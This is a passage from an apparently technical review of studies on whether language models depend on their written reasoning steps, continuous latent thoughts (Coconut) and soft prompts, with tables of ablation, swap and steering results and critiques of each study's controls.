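Jia and Mu argue that they do. GSM8K was both their easiest set and the only one with numerical edits in the main experiment, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of edit type. The table shows how often Gemma followed the error.

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
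| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of edit did more damage on the harder task. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar increase from GSM8K to BIG-Bench Hard. Plausibly, the model has to rely on its written work for hard questions because it has no other way to reach the answer, as it does for easy ones.

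Earlier evidence supports this explanation. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied less on written reasoning for easier addition problems, and that larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks tested. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises other work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found no such increase. Patching a stated step in Qwen3-4B produced the predicted answer in 75–79% of cases, whether the question needed two lookups or six. In Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. They conclude that steps become decorative on harder problems for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

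The two studies vary difficulty in different ways. Jia and Mu rank tasks by how often the model gets them right, which probably reflects how easily it can manage without a particular step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane add lookups, which also gives the model more chances to lose track of the patched name before answering. If the model carried a change through each added lookup with a probability of 0.8, the change would survive five of them only 33% of the time, even if the model used every step.

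The results for Qwen3-1.7B show some sign of this. Editing the text always gave a rate 9 to 19 points higher than patching did, so the rate for text edits must have fallen from at least 77% with two lookups to at most 49% with six. The smaller model was becoming worse at carrying any change through to the end, so the fall in its patching rate is poor evidence that it had stopped using its steps.

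Training also affects how often a model follows an error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed only 2.7% of errors on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although it had answered just 52.4% and 20.2% of the original questions correctly. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that the model acquired during training for reasoning. If they are right, a model can rely heavily on its written steps and still rarely follow a false one. Difficulty makes a model more likely to depend on a written step when it leaves the model no other way to reach the answer, but a model that checks its work may keep the right answer on hard questions too.

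## Continuous thoughts and soft prompts: content or position?

Some models reason partly in vectors that do not correspond to any words. Engineers can also change a model's behaviour by inserting such vectors into its input. When researchers replaced these vectors with uninformative ones, accuracy often hardly changed. The model may not use the vectors at all, or it may use the positions they fill, regardless of content.

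### Vectors in place of words

When a model writes out its reasoning, its last layer produces a vector at each position, and the model uses that vector to choose one token. The next input is the chosen token's embedding. If the last layer also represented a second plausible step, the next input does not include that information.

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the choice of a token and feeds the last layer's vector straight back in. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, write the rule as

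zₖ = h(ℓₖ − 1), input at position ℓₖ := zₖ

where zₖ is the k-th thought, ℓₖ is its position and h(ℓₖ − 1) is the last layer's vector one position earlier. After a set number of thoughts, the model goes back to writing tokens.

Training begins with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. The loss covers only the text that the model still writes, so nothing directly specifies what a thought should contain. The hope is that one thought can hold several candidate steps at once, letting the model explore them in parallel (Kshirsagar, 2026, *The Weight of Silence*).

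A soft prompt is also a set of vectors in the input, but it usually comes from a separate training process instead of from the model's own run. In the standard method, prompt tuning, engineers freeze the model, place a few vectors P in front of the text's vectors X, and adjust only P to maximise

log p(Y | [P; X])

where Y is the right answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *XPROMPT*, found early on that some of the trained vectors can do harm. They started with 20 vectors, removed those to which the loss was least sensitive, along with parts of others, and retrained the rest. Average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points. Some of this gain may come from the retraining.

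### How a vector can matter whatever it contains

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so any weight on an inserted vector comes at the expense of the ordinary tokens. Suppose that a head can attend to n ordinary tokens and L inserted vectors, and that the inserted vectors get a total weight of w. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) splits the head's output into two parts:

output = (1 − w) · (weighted average over the ordinary tokens) + (contribution of the inserted vectors)

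The first part shrinks as w grows, even if the inserted vectors themselves contribute nothing. In the small circuits, the filled position affected the output in this way regardless of which vector it held.

The total weight is

w = L / (L + n · eᵍ)

where g measures how much higher the ordinary tokens score than the inserted vectors. If they score equally, g is 0, and 20 inserted vectors among 100 ordinary tokens get a weight of 20/120, or 0.17. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens they get 0.02. Inserted vectors should therefore have most influence on the first tokens that the model writes. The measurements in *From Noise to Diversity* fit this, since attention to the inserted vectors fell as the text grew.

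Content still matters somewhat, because a vector's score depends on it. But many different vectors can get moderate scores, and all of those will weaken the other tokens' contribution in much the same way.

A position can also serve as workspace. Even when the input vector is replaced, the layers above it can still attend to the question, and later tokens can attend to what those layers compute. Some engineers train models with "pause tokens", which carry no message and only give the model more positions to compute in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses a similar design as a control for Coconut. The control keeps the thought positions and the staged training, but fills the positions with learned vectors instead of the model's own fed-back states. According to Kshirsagar, models without the feedback or the staged training still showed an internal pattern that earlier work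 had taken as a sign of reasoning in the continuous thoughts.

For accuracy, the two effects are

content effect = accuracy with the original vectors − accuracy with uninformative vectors

position effect = accuracy with uninformative vectors − accuracy without the positions

and they add up to the total benefit of inserting the original vectors. Replacing the vectors measures only the content effect. Both effects also depend on which uninformative vectors the researcher chooses.

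### Swapping thoughts between questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped models' continuous thoughts between questions. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five continuous thoughts and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning. With LLaMA 3 8B, swapping continuous thoughts changed accuracy from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%.

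| Model | Accuracy, thoughts swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy, written reasoning swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that continuous thoughts are placeholders and that the underlying model probably does the reasoning without them. But swapping the thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers. In LLaMA 3 8B, almost as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so at most 8.9% can have gone from right to wrong.

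These changes don't show that the thoughts contained useful reasoning, because any disturbance might flip low-confidence answers. A helpful control would insert the thoughts the model produces for a paraphrase of the same question. If this also changed 18% of the answers, question-specific content would seem to matter little.

The comparison with written reasoning exaggerates the contrast. Reasoning copied from another question is readable but wrong, and it may name a different option. Li and Janson would call this spoofing. Accuracy for two of the models fell to about 25%, which is the score expected from guessing among four options and roughly the score expected from following the other question's reasoning. This is good evidence that the models read the written steps, but much weaker evidence that they needed their own steps to answer the question.

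The models may not have needed the thoughts for this test either. They had learned to use thoughts on the PrOntoQA logic puzzles, but many exam questions test knowledge that a model can recall directly. Measuring accuracy with the thoughts removed would show whether they helped on exam questions.

### Steering towards harmlessness

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also steered the thoughts. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then edited the thoughts just enough to bring the probe's estimate of harmfulness below a threshold. The table shows how often this changed the model's response as intended.

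| Model | Written reasoning steered | Thoughts steered | All tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

Steering every token works as a positive control in three of the models but mostly fails in Falcon, so the 0% for Falcon's thoughts is uninformative. In Qwen, steering the thoughts worked nearly as well as steering written reasoning. Only the two LLaMA models show a clear difference between the two, and the number of steered tokens may explain part of it, because written reasoning usually takes many more than five tokens.

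A larger problem is that harmfulness is not a reasoning step. Thoughts trained on logic puzzles might encode the model's progress through a puzzle and nothing about whether a request is harmful. A second version of the experiment, which steered the models towards a persona, has the same weakness. A much more direct test of the claim about reasoning would be to steer a thought towards a wrong intermediate conclusion and check whether the model gives the answer that follows from it.

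Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B with Coconut on exam questions for which option C was right about 75% of the time. Afterwards, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on balanced data. Coconut evidently did not prevent the model from learning this shortcut. Showing that the continuous thoughts caused the model to learn it would require training a model with written reasoning on the same questions for comparison.

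### When the task needs the thoughts

Whether replacing the thoughts changes the answer can depend on the question format. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. In one version, the model chose between the right answer and a wrong one, and in the other it produced the number itself. At points throughout training, they replaced all the thoughts with random vectors of the same length and counted how many answers changed.

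When questions had two options, the replacement changed fewer answers as training went on. Without options it changed more, and the effect was still large at the end of training. Replacing the thoughts with those from other questions gave the same contrast. The base model, training recipe and underlying problems were the same in both cases, so the null result on multiple-choice questions should not be generalized to all continuous thoughts.

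Kshirsagar summarises a seemingly different finding from *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), in which several methods stayed accurate on GSM8K when noise was added to their thoughts. The two results may be compatible, since adding noise, unlike replacing the thought, leaves some of the original in place. The paper also reports that Coconut became considerably more accurate when its training kept including examples from earlier stages, where some steps were still in words.

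ProsQA, a set of puzzles that Hao and colleagues used to argue for parallel search, also offers two options. Each puzzle describes a network of connections and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. In the original experiments with GPT-2, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues reproduced, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. (On GSM8K the order was reversed, with 34.1% for Coconut and 42.9% for written reasoning.)

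Jin and colleagues changed connections in 405 of these puzzles so that the other candidate became the right answer. As training replaced the second and third written steps with thoughts, GPT-2's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But of the puzzles it got right, it switched to the new answer after the edit in only 28.3%, down from 69.5%. The model also became less sensitive to having its thoughts replaced. It may have found a shortcut that needed neither the full chain of connections nor the thoughts.

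A shortcut doesn't explain everything. On 41 of the puzzles, the model followed the edit both before this decline and at the end of training. On the edited versions of these puzzles, replacing the thoughts at first lowered the model's margin for the answer by a median of 1.93 in log-probability, but by the end it lowered the margin by only 0.13. The model still responded to the relevant connections, but it had almost stopped depending on what its thoughts contained.

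### Six interventions on a chess model

In July 2026, Kshirsagar tested a chess model's continuous thoughts before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for legal, good moves. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, had first learned to explain each position in five written sections before giving a move. Coconut training then replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. The table shows how often the move was legal when Kshirsagar intervened on those thoughts.

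| Content of the four positions | Before reinforcement learning, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Exact zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

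On the larger set, using the average thought lowered the rate by 0.2 points. The paired results give a 90% interval of −0.9 to +0.5 points, so the board-specific content of the thoughts contributed at most about one point in this comparison. The interval for random vectors is −2.4 to 0.0, which is consistent with a loss of up to 2.4 points.

Removing the positions lowered the rate of legal moves by 2.0 points, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 3.4. This loss is real but small, which limits what the other interventions could have found. If four thoughts raise the rate by only about two points in total, there is little benefit for their content to explain.

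The benefit might be small for at least two reasons. After its thoughts, the model still writes three sections about the board position and can look at the board again as it does so, so it has another chance to work out anything a thought contained. The thoughts, which Kshirsagar calls a fixed scaffold, also hardly vary from board to board. At each of the four thought positions, the vectors for different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, although the four vectors for a single board differed considerably.

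Kshirsagar also tried to read the thoughts with a tool that converts internal activations into likely upcoming words. On written chess reasoning, the tool identified the next piece about 94% of the time, but its output on the thoughts was mostly incoherent. The chess result is a positive control only for content that resembles words, and a thought could hold information in another form. Thoughts with a cosine similarity of 0.99 could also still carry different information, because two vectors of equal length that similar differ by about 14% of their length.

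### What breaks when the thoughts are zero

Exact zeros reduced the rate of legal moves from 56.7% to 11.3%, which shows that the model does not ignore these positions. The damage seems to have little to do with chess. The scoring program could extract a move from only 19.0% of the outputs, but about 59% of those moves were legal, roughly the same as in the undisturbed model. The boards that still got a readable answer may have been easier than average. With padding tokens, 83.3% of outputs were readable, and a similar share of those moves, about 55%, were legal.

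Kshirsagar points out that the model never received a zero vector in training. Jin and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to zeros in a model trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to match its own written reasoning while using continuous thoughts. At the end of training on ProsQA, replacing the thoughts with average vectors changed 0.4% of the answers, while random vectors changed 1.4% and zeros changed 36.9%. A researcher who used only zeros would conclude that the thoughts were important, but most of the effect comes from giving the model an input it cannot handle.

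*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that in each of four models that reason about images, at least one uninformative replacement for the thoughts kept accuracy roughly the same. The paper argues that one such replacement is enough to show that the model can reach that accuracy without the original thoughts, even if other replacements lower it. Optimal ablation relies on the same reasoning. But the model may still use the original thoughts when it has them.

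Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust without making it rely on its thoughts. With zeros in place of the thoughts, the model kept 2% of its original rate of legal moves before reinforcement learning and 16% afterwards. But the number of boards on which the move became illegal was about the same, 47 before and 49 after, so the gain depends on measuring losses as a share of the starting rate. The experiment also used only one training run.

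A similar experiment led other researchers to the opposite view. Kshirsagar describes a model, Switch, which solves mathematics problems with thoughts like Coconut's. On problems where the model had used its thoughts and answered correctly, replacing the thoughts with zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Replacing them with random vectors lowered it by 9.5 points, and skipping them lowered it by 19.0. The Switch team took this as evidence that the thoughts contribute to the model's answers. By the definitions above, the 19.0-point loss from skipping is half content effect and half position effect.

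But the Switch result includes only problems that the model solved without intervention. Accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so an intervention that flips answers at random would look harmful. In the swap experiment, Zhang, Tang and colleagues could have reported a loss of accuracy instead of a null result if they had counted only the questions that LLaMA 3 8B originally got right.

### Removing, transplanting and editing thoughts

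In a June 2026 paper, Chang and colleagues argue that continuous thoughts encode reasoning and that the earliest ones matter most. They showed that a linear map can turn these thoughts into good approximations of a model's internal states during written reasoning, so the thoughts seem to carry information about the reasoning steps. They then intervened on the thoughts in several ways.

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
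|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Take a gradient step towards the right answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The targeted edits changed more answers than any other intervention on thoughts, and they rule out the possibility that the model is insensitive to these positions. But Chang and colleagues chose the edits for their effect on the answer. Engineers train a soft prompt in the same way, by adjusting an input vector until the right answer becomes more probable, and this can succeed whether or not the original vector contained any reasoning. The edits therefore show that a thought can control the answer, but not that it normally does.

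The transplant is closer to the swap experiment and gave a similar result. Replacing the thoughts with those from another problem changed only 2.5% of the answers, while removing them changed 10.7%. Having the positions therefore seems to matter more than which problem's thoughts fill them. Keeping the first thought and removing the rest lowered the share of changed answers only from 10.7% to 8.7%, which is weak support for the claim that early thoughts are critical.

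Chang and colleagues nevertheless say that a transplant carries over a plan from the other problem. Their evidence is a directional score of 48.3%, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If this score counts how often the probability shifted towards the other problem's answer, a random shift would score about 50%. Because so few answers changed, the transplant is better evidence that problem-specific content had little effect than that a plan was transferred.

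They also used their findings to make small edits to the thoughts, which raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across three models and two training methods. Testing random edits of the same size would help show whether these gains depend on the thoughts' meaning.

### Random soft prompts

*From Noise to Diversity*, published in May 2026, examined the same question for trained soft prompts. It replaced the vectors in three existing methods with Random Soft Prompts, keeping their number and position the same. Random Soft Prompts are vectors drawn at random with the same overall mean and spread as the model's token vectors.

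TTSV tunes 20 vectors to make the model's predictions more certain, LTPO tunes 8 vectors for each problem to raise the model's confidence, and SoftCoT inserts 4 vectors produced with the help of an assistant model. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH-500 competition problems.

| Inserted vectors | TTSV | LTPO | SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 72.33% | 74.07% | 72.87% |
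| Random | 75.13% | 73.80% | 73.67% |
| Trained, with the numbers in each vector shuffled | 71.93% | 74.00% | 74.80% |
| Overtrained | 4.20% | not tested | 30.60% |

Neither random replacement nor shuffling consistently lowered accuracy. To check that the model wasn't ignoring the vectors, the experimenters trained TTSV and SoftCoT again with a learning rate 1,000 times as high. The resulting vectors reduced accuracy to 4.20% for TTSV and 30.60% for SoftCoT, so the vectors in these positions can affect the output.

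Like the zeros in the chess model, the overtrained vectors are a positive control only for severe damage, so the experiment could still have missed the loss of a small benefit.

The inserted vectors also provided hardly any benefit to lose, since the model scored 73.00% without them. The results for random vectors split the total benefit as follows, in percentage points.

| | TTSV | LTPO | SoftCoT |
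|---|---|---|---|
| Content effect | −2.80 | +0.27 | −0.80 |
| Position effect | +2.13 | +0.80 | +0.67 |
| Total benefit of the trained vectors | −0.67 | +1.07 | −0.13 |

These differences are small for a test of 500 problems, and the trained methods' scores varied by around a point between repetitions. On GSM8K and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, all three trained methods scored slightly below the model without inserted vectors. So the replacement experiment shows that training gave these vectors little that helped this model. It cannot show that the benefit of a successful soft prompt comes from its position, because none of these prompts had a clear benefit.

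Position effects can be large in other settings. Putting random vectors in front of the input raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 34.40% to 61.56% when the prompts used a chat format, which the model had not been trained on. Random vectors also lowered the GSM8K score of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.75% to 76.30%. The vectors were untrained, so learned content cannot explain either change.

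Random vectors can also change what the model writes while leaving its accuracy about the same. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, they moved 21.9% of the first token's probability to tokens outside the original ten most likely, but average accuracy was still 73.3%. When the model made 16 attempts at each AIME problem, drawing new random vectors each time raised the number of problems solved at least once from 6 (20.0%) to 11 (36.7%). The size of that gain is uncertain with so few problems, but a researcher who looked only at average accuracy would miss a considerable change in behaviour.

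### A soft prompt whose content matters

A fairer test of learned content needs a soft prompt that clearly helps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) trained such prompts in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They paired a model from before reinforcement learning (the student) with one from after it (the teacher), then trained 256 vectors to make the student produce the teacher's correct answers, without changing the student's weights. In 22 of 23 cases, the student gained at least 90% as much as the teacher had from reinforcement learning. For one 20-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 76.53% to 89.67%, compared with the teacher's 90.21%.

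For this model, the trained soft-prompt vectors removed 86.8% of the KL divergence between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The same number of untrained starting vectors removed 2%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the vectors' learned content rather than on filling the positions.

The prompt mainly makes the student check its work, for example by making "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely. Written instructions to check each result, placed at the same position, removed at most 2.1% of the divergence.

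The trained vectors look almost identical to the starting ones, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.999. A high cosine doesn't show that the remaining difference is unimportant, and the same caution applies to the chess model, where the similarity between boards was only 0.99. The chess study's better evidence is that replacing the thoughts with random vectors did little harm.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also traced how the prompt reaches the output. Response tokens can attend to the prompt directly, or question tokens can attend to it and pass information on to the response. The researchers blocked attention to the prompt for different groups of tokens and measured how much of the prompt's improvement remained.

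| Tokens that could attend to the soft prompt | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 100% |
| Response tokens only | 80% |
| Input tokens only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

The last row shows that making the input longer has almost no effect if no token can read the added vectors. The shares for the two separate routes add up to 113%, so each route can partly substitute for the other. Blocking the route through the input removes 20% of the improvement, although that route alone can provide 33%.

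Response tokens at different positions also take different information from the prompt. In one layer, the researchers gave every response token the same average of what the tokens normally take from the prompt. With only the direct route open, this reduced the share of the improvement from 80% to 28%. If the prompt only diluted attention or added the same vector everywhere, averaging should have reduced its effect much less. These figures come from one prompt and have no confidence intervals, but the contrast between trained and untrained vectors is too large to be explained by imprecise measurement.

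Even a soft prompt with useful content can seem almost unnecessary when others are present. On another model, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained separate prompts for mathematics, code, science and instruction following. The science prompt alone raised the score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions by 4.9 points. Removing it from the full set of four lowered the score by only 1.5 points, because the mathematics prompt provided much of the same benefit.
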